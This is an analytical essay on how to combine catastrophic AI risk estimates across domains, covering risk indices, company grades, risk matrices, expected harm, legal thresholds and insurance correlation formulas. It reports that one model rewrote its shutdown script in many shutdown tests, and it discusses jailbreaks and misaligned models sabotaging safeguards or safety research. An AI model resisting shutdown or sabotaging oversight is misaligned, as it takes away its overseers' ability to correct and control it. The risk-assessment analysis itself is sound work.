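Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it but had no veto over the findings. Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring platform, which gives each model a separate risk index in each domain. The index rises with a capability score, based on tests of what the model can do, and falls with a safety score, based on tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests.

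A weighted sum would be a poor way to combine capability and safeguards. Suppose one model has a capability of 80 out of 100 and safeguards that stop 90% of misuse, while another has a capability of 2 and no safeguards. Averaging capability with the percentage of misuse that gets through gives 45 for the first model and 51 for the second, so the nearly useless model looks more dangerous. Multiplying them gives 8 and 2, which is the sensible order. Safeguards matter more when a model is more capable, and weighted sums leave out this kind of interaction.

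According to the platform's first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025, the highest index recorded so far had risen over a year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. A second version of the platform came out on 19 July 2026. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may measure things differently, so these increases may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

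Concordia AI reports its indices separately for each domain. In May, the newsletter's headline was that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. An average across the domains could have shown a modest improvement and hidden the stagnation.

The DeepSeek assessment contains one overall statement that needs no weights. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest proprietary and open-weight models in all five domains. This is useful but fairly weak, because a different model may lead in each domain. A model that came third in all five, behind one proprietary and one open-weight model each time, would also fit the description, yet it could be the most dangerous by total score.

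Concordia AI also warns that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without external guardrails and in 12% with them, though it often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the domain. Anyone can run an open-weight model without guardrails, so a single score for the model would have to assume one way of using it.

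That warning also applies to the conclusion in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* that Claude Opus 4.5 was the safest frontier model of the time. The newsletter based this on the model having the lowest score on the centre's risk capabilities index.

### Grading companies instead of risks

The best-known overall score in AI safety, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades how responsibly nine companies behave, not the combined level of biological, cyber, autonomy and misalignment risk. The summer edition, published in July, has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, using evidence up to 3 June. Grades run from F, worth 0, to A+, worth 4.3. The institute averaged the experts' grades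 in each area, then averaged the six areas with equal weight.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Lowest grade in any area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

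The top three companies all get their lowest grades in existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic has a D+ there and a B+ in information sharing, and averaging with equal weights lets the B+ largely offset the D+. If each company's overall grade were its lowest grade instead of its average, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie, and six of the nine companies would fail instead of three.

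The experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked, which let them use their judgement. But the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a grade changed because of the company or because of the weights. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions. In the same period the institute added two indicators on current harms, one for safety incidents and one for military use, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's older practices got worse.

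The evidence also has gaps, since most of it comes from documents the companies published and only five of the nine answered the institute's questionnaire. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The outside panel partly protects against bias, but the institute chose the indicators.

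The larger limitation for an overall verdict is that good practice and low risk are different things. Anthropic ranked first, yet the institute itself describes the company's Mythos system as having an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws. DeepSeek got an F, but Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's newer model was less capable of harm than the leading models. A careful company with a very dangerous model may pose more risk than a careless one with a weak model, and the index isn't designed to distinguish between these cases.

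Explicit weights can produce odd results. In an older scoring sheet, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), classifying known risks counts for 40% of a company's risk identification score, and looking for unknown risks through open-ended testing counts for 20%. Meta scored 13% on the first and 0% on the second but had the highest total of the five companies, 33%, so it must have averaged about 70% on the remaining criteria. Because the weights are public, readers can work this out and decide whether they agree with the weighting.

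Scores like these are better suited to showing companies what they could improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of twelve developers. It estimates that a company adopting every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median, which is useful to know even for someone who doesn't trust the ranking.

### How the Dutch government scores unlike hazards

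Governments had to compare unlike catastrophes long before AI developers did. Since 2007 the Netherlands has assessed hazards such as floods, pandemics and cyberattacks with a common method. Analysts write a scenario for each hazard and score its impact on criteria including deaths, costs and disruption of daily life.

Wijnmalen (2009) describes an early version with ten equally weighted criteria. Because equal weights couldn't represent everyone's values, the analysts also added up the scores under four other sets of weights, called profiles. They put a lot of work into sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the results change when the inputs do. Some users misread the indicators, and the analysts drastically revised the scoring of two criteria.

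An AI developer could use profiles in the same way. Suppose four groups of experts gave biology weights of 0.25, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7. On the 1, 2, 3 scale, B would score as more dangerous under the first two profiles and A under the last two. The developer should then report that the order depends on the weights and changes at a biology weight of 0.5. Averaging the profiles would give biology a weight of 0.475 and rank B as slightly more dangerous, which would hide the disagreement between the groups.

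The most useful idea in the Dutch method is to weight kinds of harm, whereas a weighted score of AI domains weights kinds of hazard. Users of the method decide how much deaths matter compared with costs and apply the same answer to floods and cyberattacks, so they don't have to decide how much a flood matters compared with a cyberattack. An AI developer could likewise score a biological and a cyber catastrophe on the same criteria. The developer would still have to estimate how large each catastrophe would be, but the method would separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts.

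The current guide to the method, Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), begins with impact criteria, as the first version did.

Nas explains in a Dutch master's thesis on the method that the sum excludes likelihood, which experts rate separately on an ordinal five-point scale. The analysts then plot each scenario by impact and likelihood in a risk matrix and use the result to recommend which safety measures to prioritize.

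### What is wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table with likelihood or frequency bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Each cell has a rating, often a colour from green to red. According to Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), many people believe that these ratings reflect an underlying numerical ranking. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, tested that belief mathematically and found that it often does not hold.

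Typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and can even rate smaller risks higher than larger ones. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

A matrix with four cells is enough to show how. Let frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5, and let the size of a risk be their product. A hazard in the lower half on both scales is "low", and a hazard in the upper half on just one is "medium". Now take hazards whose frequency and severity add up to 0.75. One with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 has a risk of 0.14 and is "low". One with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has a risk of 0.065 and is "medium". Among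 these hazards, a "medium" one is always a smaller risk than a "low" one, so the matrix ranks every such pair wrongly, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right.

Catastrophic AI risks could easily follow this pattern. Cyberattacks are common and usually do limited damage, while an engineered pandemic would be rare and could kill millions. Safety work strengthens the pattern because people try hardest to prevent the most severe events, which makes those events rarer.

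Risk matrices can also underrate rare catastrophes. It seems reasonable to require that every hazard in a red cell be a larger risk than every hazard in a green one. But the lowest frequency band reaches down to zero, so even its most severe cell contains hazards that carry almost no risk, and making that cell red would break the requirement. A matrix that meets the requirement will therefore never give its top rating to a hazard in the rarest band, however many people the hazard could kill. The remedy is to divide that band more finely, so that a yearly chance of 3% and one of 0.001% don't share a cell.

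Cox adds that severity is hard to categorise when the consequences are uncertain, so two people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. Developers also can't use the categories to allocate resources effectively. If biology is red and cyber is yellow, the colours don't show whether ten more engineers would reduce risk more in biology or in cyber.

Defenders of matrices mostly appeal to how people use them. Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, accepts that matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but argues that they can also keep a workshop on track and start a robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot also compares testing a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people take the drug. This objection is fair for workshops, where participants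 know a lot about each hazard that the matrix leaves out. It is a much weaker defence of a published verdict, because outside readers may see only the colour. Cox recommended using matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgements behind them, and noted that little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

*The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) mentions another common defence of matrices, that no other approach is available. For AI risks this is only partly true. An assessor who puts a hazard in a cell has already judged that its frequency and severity each lie within a range. If the bands have numbers, the developer can publish those ranges next to the colour, and readers can see how much the two hazards overlap. A matrix whose bands have only names has the same weakness as the scores of 1, 2 and 3.

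## Converting every domain to expected harm

An assessor who can put numbers on likelihood and severity doesn't need the coloured cells of a risk matrix, because multiplying the two numbers gives the size of a risk directly. Let *pᵢ* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe in domain *i*, and *hᵢ* the harm it would do. The expected harm per year is then

*E* = *p₁h₁* + *p₂h₂* + *p₃h₃* + *p₄h₄*.

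A 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 500,000 people comes to 5,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, and in 99% of them the catastrophe kills nobody. Catastrophes in one domain also vary in size, so *hᵢ* is an average too. If a biological catastrophe had a 90% chance of killing 100,000 people and a 10% chance of killing 9.1 million, *hᵢ* would be 1 million, although neither outcome is close to that.

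When a developer adds up expected harm across domains, a better result in cyber can make up for a worse one in biology, but only if it prevents as much expected harm as the biology result adds. Splitting a domain doesn't change the total as long as the developer splits the probability too, so a developer can't pass by redrawing its domains, as it could if each domain had its own limit.

Adding up harm across domains requires a common unit. Counting deaths works for pandemics but misses most of the damage from cyberattacks, which is financial. Money can cover both if someone puts a price on a death. A developer can also set a threshold for harm, count each event above it as one catastrophe, and add up the probabilities. This avoids estimating how large each catastrophe would be.

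### The size limit in California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, has a limit of this kind. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The full definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires that the model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Automated research isn't one of these acts, so it counts only if it leads to one of them.

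The limits imply an exchange rate between casualties and dollars. If 50 deaths or serious injuries are as bad as $1 billion in damage, each one is equivalent to $20 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version of the bill with a limit of 100 people and the same $1 billion, or $10 million each. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, implies something like $100 million. Anyone who used these limits to add deaths to dollars would be treating them as prices on human life, which they probably weren't meant to be.

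A size limit discards information about harms both above and below it. An attack that kills 51 people and a pandemic that kills 50 million each count as one catastrophe. An incident that injures 40 people and destroys $900 million of property doesn't count, because the act doesn't combine injuries with property damage. A thousand separate attacks that cost $50 million each don't count either, although they add up to $50 billion.

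Suppose the invented percentages for A and B are the chances of an event above the limit. Then A has 0.033 expected events a year and B has 0.04, so B ranks as worse whether A's biological catastrophe would kill 60 people or 60 million.

This is a reasonable way to write a law, since the legislature had to settle which risks companies must assess and which incidents they must report, but it is a poor way to compare two models that both pose catastrophic risks. In its February report, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, gives existential threats as an example, and leaves the statutory thresholds to separate documents.

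### Anthropic's footnotes and its August formula

A footnote in the February report defines expected damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all potential harms. Anthropic uses this idea to prioritize threats. For example, it puts pandemics ahead of chemical attacks because a biological attack could do so much damage that the expected harm is substantial even if few people attempt one. Chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to detect them.

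The expected harm from sabotage is harder to estimate, since a model that corrupts safety research doesn't kill anyone directly. In another footnote, Anthropic estimates it by its effect on other dangers. It reasons that if AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the added expected harm would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophes themselves. If those catastrophes accounted for 20,000 expected deaths a year, sabotage would add 10,000.

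This gives misalignment the same unit as biology without anyone having to guess how many people a misaligned model would kill. But 10,000 deaths a year is the harm if the sabotage takes place. If the chance of that is 10%, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year.

In August Anthropic defined misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. It divided the risk from its eight pathways into three terms, for misalignment that is known, unknown and pervasive (present across a wide range of situations), or unknown and context-dependent (present only in particular ones). Each term is a product:

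risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

Anthropic fills in the factors with words instead of numbers.

| Misalignment | Probability and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Occurs, but expected harm is low | Likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely, with no separate claim about the size of the harm | Somewhat likely to prevent it |
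| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely to prevent it |

Without an estimate of how many people a risk could harm, calling it "very unlikely" isn't enough to reassure. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a yearly chance of 0.1% and safeguards would prevent half the harm. If it would otherwise kill 1 million people, the expected harm is 500 deaths a year, but if it would otherwise kill 1 billion, the expected harm is 500,000 deaths a year.

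Mowshowitz accepts the definition and the three factors as accounting identities, but he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harm of individual computations or what they would do with the total. He also rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to deal with unknown pervasive misalignment, because if the company has failed to detect it, it has probably failed to mitigate it too.

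That objection applies to any formula whose factors depend on each other. Anthropic accepts that several of its claims would fail together if its models had strong covert capabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do. If they don't, the chance of misalignment is 0.1% and safeguards miss 10% of the harm. If they do, the chance is 5% and safeguards miss 90%. Averaging each factor separately gives 0.59% and 18%, whose product is about 0.11%. The correct calculation multiplies the factors within each case before averaging, which gives 0.46%, over four times as much.

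Still, Mowshowitz could object to one factor of one term, which he couldn't have done if Anthropic had published only the word "low".

### From benchmark scores to dollars

One of the first attempts to put numbers on such factors concerns cyber. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray, Quarks and several of the others worked at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk. For each kind of attack, the expected damage per year is

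number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

With 100 attackers, 10 attempts each, a 5% chance of success and $2 million of damage per successful attack, the expected damage is $100 million. If AI raised every factor by half, it would be about $506 million, so modest help at each point can produce a large overall increase. Across the nine models, no single factor consistently accounted for most of the change.

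An attacker has to complete a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving between machines, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Five steps with an 80% chance each give a 33% chance overall. If AI raises each to 90%, the overall chance becomes 59%. The team estimated what attackers could do without useful AI from past incidents and other published data, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model.

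Two benchmarks link the estimates to AI capability. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to find flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. Experts then imagined an attacker with an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and estimated each factor for that attacker. Their answers form a table in which anyone can look up the probabilities for a new model by the hardest task it solves.

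The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For every factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They discussed their answers at a workshop and then estimated again. One scenario, ransomware against small businesses, required 50 sets of these estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and had a human expert check for implausible values.

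A computer simulation then drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them. It used one expert's ranges at a time, so that someone who was pessimistic about one factor stayed pessimistic about the rest.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The two groups differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. After the estimates were multiplied together, the human and simulated results for the increase in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

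The human estimates also had a long tail. Their mean was above the middle half of the results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected damage. A small change in how experts treat such outcomes can change the answer. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the models showed less risk with the AI of 2025 than without AI. The researchers think this was partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off some of the largest losses. For example, if an attack has a 95% chance of costing $1 million and a 5% chance of costing $100 million, the average is $5.95 million. An expert who leaves out the larger figure reduces the average to $1 million.

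These models couldn't simply be used as the cyber term in an overall judgment. They measure only economic damage, although attacks on infrastructure can kill people. They assume attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, so they don't measure residual risk. The researchers also favoured types of attack that were common in the past, which may not include the most catastrophic ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes similar models that include defences. In its phishing example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on the AI's command of language and the quality of the email filter. But it, too, calls for more research before anyone can build such models systematically.

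Benchmarks also have a maximum score, so the table gives the same probabilities to all models that can solve the hardest task, however much they differ. Axios reported that Anthropic's most concrete tests had reached a similar limit by August.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper from the same project, describes the general method for use in other domains. Biology will be harder, because attacks are rare and test scores are difficult to interpret. Anthropic's February report summarises a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet, but all the participants made critical errors. If one such error is enough to ruin a plan, none of the plans would have worked, and the model would not have increased the chance of success. Anthropic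 adds that it doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, and that experts disagree about how much hands-on knowledge they would need.

Anthropic's August estimates for novel weapons range from 1 in 20,000 to 2% per decade. If such a weapon would kill 10 million people, the expected harm is between 500 and 200,000 deaths per decade.

### Models A and B in deaths

Suppose a biological catastrophe would kill 1 million people. If model A has a 3% chance per year of causing one and model B has a 1% chance, their expected deaths are 30,000 and 10,000 a year. Counting only biological risk, model A's expected harm is three times model B's.

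Now add misalignment, which has a yearly chance of 0.1% for A and 1% for B. If a misalignment catastrophe would kill *M* people, the totals are

A: 30,000 + 0.001*M*

B: 10,000 + 0.01*M*.

B is worse when 0.009*M* is greater than 20,000, which happens once *M* exceeds about 2.2 million.

| Deaths in a misalignment catastrophe | Model A, expected deaths a year | Model B, expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
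| 100,000 | 30,100 | 11,000 |
| 1 million | 31,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 million | 40,000 | 110,000 |
| 8 billion | 8.03 million | 80.01 million |

This calculation leaves out cyber and autonomy. B is riskier in both, so counting any deaths from them would lower the point at which B becomes worse.

The ranking also depends on the probabilities. If both kinds of catastrophe would kill 1 million people, A is worse, by 31,000 to 20,000. But if B's chance of a misalignment catastrophe were above 2.1% instead of 1%, B would be worse. An assessor would need to know that chance to within about a factor of two, and experts on ransomware differ by more than that even though it has a long record of real attacks.

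### What the total takes for granted

Expected harm can rank two models even when their probabilities are uncertain, because the ranking may hold across the whole range of plausible values. The most obvious objection to the method is that nobody can estimate these probabilities, especially for misalignment, where there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. If a misalignment catastrophe would kill 1 million people and everyone agreed that B had between a 0.2% and 2% chance of causing one, A would still be worse throughout that range. If the range extended to 5%, an assessor would have to leave the two models unranked.

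Adding deaths to money requires an exchange rate, and a plausible change in that rate can reverse a conclusion. The figures Anthropic cites for COVID-19 include 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. At $20 million per death, the deaths equal $140 trillion to $260 trillion, at least ten times the lost output. At $1 million per death, they equal $7 trillion to $13 trillion, less than the lost output.

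To compare models A and B on biology and cyber alone, suppose a cyber catastrophe would do only financial damage. A causes 20,000 more expected deaths a year through biology, while B has an extra 0.9% chance of a cyber catastrophe. At $20 million per death, B is worse only if that catastrophe would cost over $44 trillion. At $1 million per death, the threshold falls to $2.2 trillion. A developer can avoid putting a dollar value on a death by reporting deaths and dollars separately, but then it can't say which model is worse overall when one is worse on deaths and the other on dollars.

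Extinction causes a different problem. If it is infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero makes the expected harm infinite, so A and B would tie with each other and with a model that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it. The formula can rank them only if extinction counts as a finite number of deaths, most obviously the roughly 8 billion people now alive. Even that number makes the other risks almost irrelevant. Any difference above 1 in 400,000 in the yearly chance of extinction would outweigh A's extra 20,000 biological deaths a year, and no existing test can detect a difference that small. Counting future generations would lower that threshold further.

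The overall judgment would then depend almost entirely on the probability assessors know least about. A developer could report the chance of extinction separately and calculate expected deaths only for smaller catastrophes. This keeps the rest of the evidence visible, but someone still has to weigh the two figures against each other.

The average may also be the wrong thing to compare. Ten thousand deaths every year and a 1% yearly chance of 1 million deaths have the same expected harm. A large country could keep functioning with 10,000 extra deaths a year, but a million at once could overwhelm its hospitals and government and cause many more. An assessor can include those further deaths in *h*, or count each death in a very large catastrophe as worse than a death in a small one. Either way, the assessor still compares averages but has to make another estimate or value judgement. People who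 care mostly about the worst years may prefer tail measures, which insurers use.

An average also doesn't show how sure the assessor is. A well-established 1% risk has the same expected harm as a risk that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. In the uncertain case, more testing before release might reveal that the risk is 1.9%.

### Do other rules avoid these choices?

Defenders of expected harm can reply that every other rule requires the same choices but leaves them implicit. In the weighted scores from the previous section, for example, equal weights and scores of 1, 2 and 3 mean that a rise from moderate to high in biology counts the same as a rise from low to moderate in misalignment. On the invented percentages, the biology step is 2 percentage points and the misalignment step is 0.9. Treating them as equal makes sense only if a misalignment catastrophe would be about 2.2 times as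 deadly as a biological one. That is the same ratio as in the calculation with deaths, but a developer using the scores would never have to state or defend it.

Setting a separate limit for each domain also involves comparing harms. If a developer accepts a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 1 million people and the same chance of a cyberattack that would kill 1,000, it is accepting 10,000 expected deaths a year from the pandemic and 10 from the cyberattack. The worst-domain rule also involves this comparison, because "high" has to be defined for each domain.

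This is a good answer to people who prefer another rule because they don't want to put a price on lives, but it is a weaker argument for publishing a single total. Dominance requires no such choices and leaves A and B unranked, which may be the right answer when the evidence is poor. A number can also look more reliable than it is, and a developer that estimates its own risks can make each factor slightly too favourable. If each of four factors is 30% too low, their product is only 24% of what it should be.

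Murray and colleagues argue more convincingly that numbers help experts find out exactly where they disagree. For A and B, the most useful figure to publish is therefore the 2.2 million deaths from a misalignment catastrophe at which their order changes. A reader who expects a much higher death toll can see why B is worse without accepting the developer's guess.

### Counting the same deaths twice

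Valuing misalignment by its effect on other risks makes it easy to count the same deaths twice. Suppose biological weapons would cause 20,000 expected deaths a year without sabotage, but a misaligned model is sabotaging the safeguards, which raises the figure to 30,000. A biology team that accurately estimates the current risk will report 30,000. If the misalignment team also reports the 10,000 deaths that sabotage adds, the developer gets a total of 40,000 instead of 30,000.

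The sum is correct only if the biology team assumes no sabotage is taking place. But if the misalignment team also leaves out deaths from weapons because it considers them part of biology, the total is 20,000, which is too low. The developer can't tell from the two figures whether it has made either mistake, so each team needs to write down what it assumed about the other's domain.

Autonomy risk has the same problem, because automated research would do much of its harm through new weapons or through AI systems with dangerous goals. A single event could then appear under autonomy and again under biology or misalignment.

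The comparison of A and B also depends on how misalignment causes harm. The threshold of 2.2 million deaths assumes that misalignment causes a separate catastrophe. Suppose instead that it only makes a biological catastrophe 50% more likely for a year, and that the chance of this happening is 0.1% for A and 1% for B. Misalignment then adds 0.1% × 50% × 30,000 = 15 expected deaths for A and 1% × 50% × 10,000 = 50 for B. A's total is 30,015 expected deaths, still about three times B's 10,050.

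When two causes multiply each other's effects, their separate contributions don't add up to the total, even if every estimate is correct. Suppose the expected harm from biological weapons starts at 10,000 deaths a year. A model that gives attackers better advice would double it to 20,000, and sabotage of the safeguards would raise it by half to 15,000. Together they would raise it to 30,000, an increase of 20,000, but the increases from each cause alone add up to only 15,000. If the developer instead measures what each cause adds when the other is already present, it gets 15,000 for the advice and 10,000 for the sabotage, which add up to 25,000, more than the actual increase.

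Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the increase by averaging each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be added. The advice's share is the average of 10,000 and 15,000, or 12,500, and the sabotage's share is the average of 5,000 and 10,000, or 7,500. The shares add up to the full 20,000. Murray and colleagues used a logarithmic version to divide the change in cyber risk among their four factors.

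A developer that wants only an overall verdict can skip this step and calculate the total of 30,000 directly, with both causes in one model. It should be careful about using Shapley values to decide what to fix. Stopping the sabotage while the model still gives better advice would prevent 10,000 expected deaths a year, more than the 7,500 that Shapley values assign to it.

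## How insurers combine risks with correlation matrices

Expected harm averages over good and bad years. Insurance regulators in the European Union look mainly at the bad years, because a bankrupt insurer can't pay its customers, however profitable it was on average. Under the Solvency II rules, in force since January 2016, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This amount is its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR).

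An insurer has to combine risks as different as a stock market crash, an earthquake and an unexpected rise in life expectancy. Different specialists estimate each risk, as virologists and security researchers do at an AI company. Most EU insurers then combine the results with a standard formula and a small table of correlations.

### The standard formula, step by step

An insurer first calculates a capital requirement for each risk separately. It takes the 99.5% quantile, the yearly loss it has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding, and subtracts the average loss it expects, because it has already set money aside for that. For many risks, the rules prescribe the very bad year that the insurer must assume. *Solvency II Delegated Regulation*, by the law firm Ashurst, gives the standard stress for one class of shares as a fall of 39%, adjusted for recent market movements. An insurer with €100 million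 in those shares would therefore start from a requirement of about €39 million.

Next, the insurer combines the requirements with the formula

*SCR* = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ *ρᵢⱼ* × *SCRᵢ* × *SCRⱼ*),

where *SCRᵢ* is the requirement for risk *i* and *ρᵢⱼ* is the correlation between risks *i* and *j*. It multiplies every requirement by every other one and by itself, multiplies each product by the correlation, adds everything up and takes the square root. A correlation of 1 means that two losses rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them.

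The top level has five groups of risks, called modules. Market risk covers investments, and default risk covers people and companies that fail to pay the insurer what they owe. The other three cover the risks of the life, health and non-life policies themselves. *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lists the correlations between the five modules.

| | Market | Default | Life | Health | Non-life |
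|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Default | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Life | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Health | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-life | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an insurer has only two modules, each with a requirement of €100 million. If their correlation is 0, the total is √(100² + 100²), or €141 million. At 0.25, it is √(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100), or €158 million. At 1, it is €200 million, the simple sum. Insurers call the reduction from the simple sum the diversification benefit. An insurer with €100 million in each of the five modules needs €308 million instead of €500 million.

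The figure for each module comes from earlier rounds of the same calculation. According to the *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024) by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, an insurer works out its earthquake exposure in each of 92 zones in France and 9 in Belgium, combines the zones into countries, and then combines the countries. After combining the five modules, the insurer adds a requirement for operational risk, such as fraud or failed computer systems, and makes a deduction related to deferred taxes.

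The method is also popular outside the EU. *Sensitivity-implied tail-correlation matrices* (Paulusch and Schlütter, 2019) mentions its use in insurance rules in the United States and China, and in banks' internal risk assessments.

The top-level matrix still has its 2009 values. The 2024 directive revising Solvency II changes only one annex, a list of company types (text on EUR-Lex). But inside the market module, the correlation between falling interest rates and spread risk will drop from 0.5 to 0.25 on 30 January 2027. Spread risk is the risk that bonds lose value because investors demand more compensation for lending to companies. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) makes this change on the grounds that the largest falls in interest rates did not coincide with the largest increases in spreads.

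With two requirements of €100 million each, this change reduces the total from €173 million to €158 million. The Commission lists it under "capital relief" and expects insurers to put the freed money into productive investments. The evidence may well justify the new value, but anyone who wants a lower total can easily get one by lowering a correlation, without changing the estimates of the individual risks.

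### Why it works for normal distributions

The formula comes from a rule for standard deviations, which measure how widely losses vary around their average. If *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of loss *i*, the standard deviation of the total is √(Σᵢ Σⱼ *ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ*). This holds for any distribution, as long as the standard deviations exist. Solvency II replaces the standard deviations with capital requirements, which gives the right answer if every requirement, including the one for the total, is the same multiple of its standard deviation.

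Normal distributions, or bell curves, meet this condition. The 99.5% quantile of a normal distribution is always 2.58 standard deviations above the average, and the total of several jointly normal losses is normal too. The formula is also exact for a somewhat wider family, the elliptical distributions, but insurance losses often don't follow one. For example, an insurer that covers houses against storms has many years with modest claims and a few with enormous ones, and reinsurance may cut off the largest losses.

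Pfeifer and Strassburger, in *Solvency II* (2008), tested the formula on other distributions. Their simplest case has two independent losses, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each loss has an average of 0.5 and a 99.5% quantile of 0.995, so its requirement is 0.495. The correlation is zero, so the formula gives √(0.495² + 0.495²), or 0.70.

The true requirement is 0.90. The total loss lies between 0 and 2, with an average of 1, and the probability that it exceeds 1.9 is 0.1² / 2, or exactly 0.5%. The requirement is 1.9 minus the average, or 0.9. The formula's result is therefore 22% too low, even though the individual requirements are correct and the losses are independent.

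The formula errs because it in effect assumes that the 99.5% quantile is as many standard deviations above the average for the total as for each loss. A loss that can't exceed 1 has little room above its average, so its quantile is only 1.7 standard deviations up, while the total's is 2.2. In Pfeifer and Strassburger's other examples with independent losses, the formula's result ranged from 25% too low to 11% too high.

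A second kind of error arises because a correlation of zero doesn't guarantee independence. Pfeifer and Strassburger kept the same two losses, divided the range of each into thirds, and changed how often the different thirds occurred together while keeping the correlation at zero.

| How often both losses are in their top third | True requirement | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times in 9 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 24.7% too low |
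| 1 time in 9 (independent) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 22.2% too low |
| Never | 0.62 | 0.70 | 13.5% too high |

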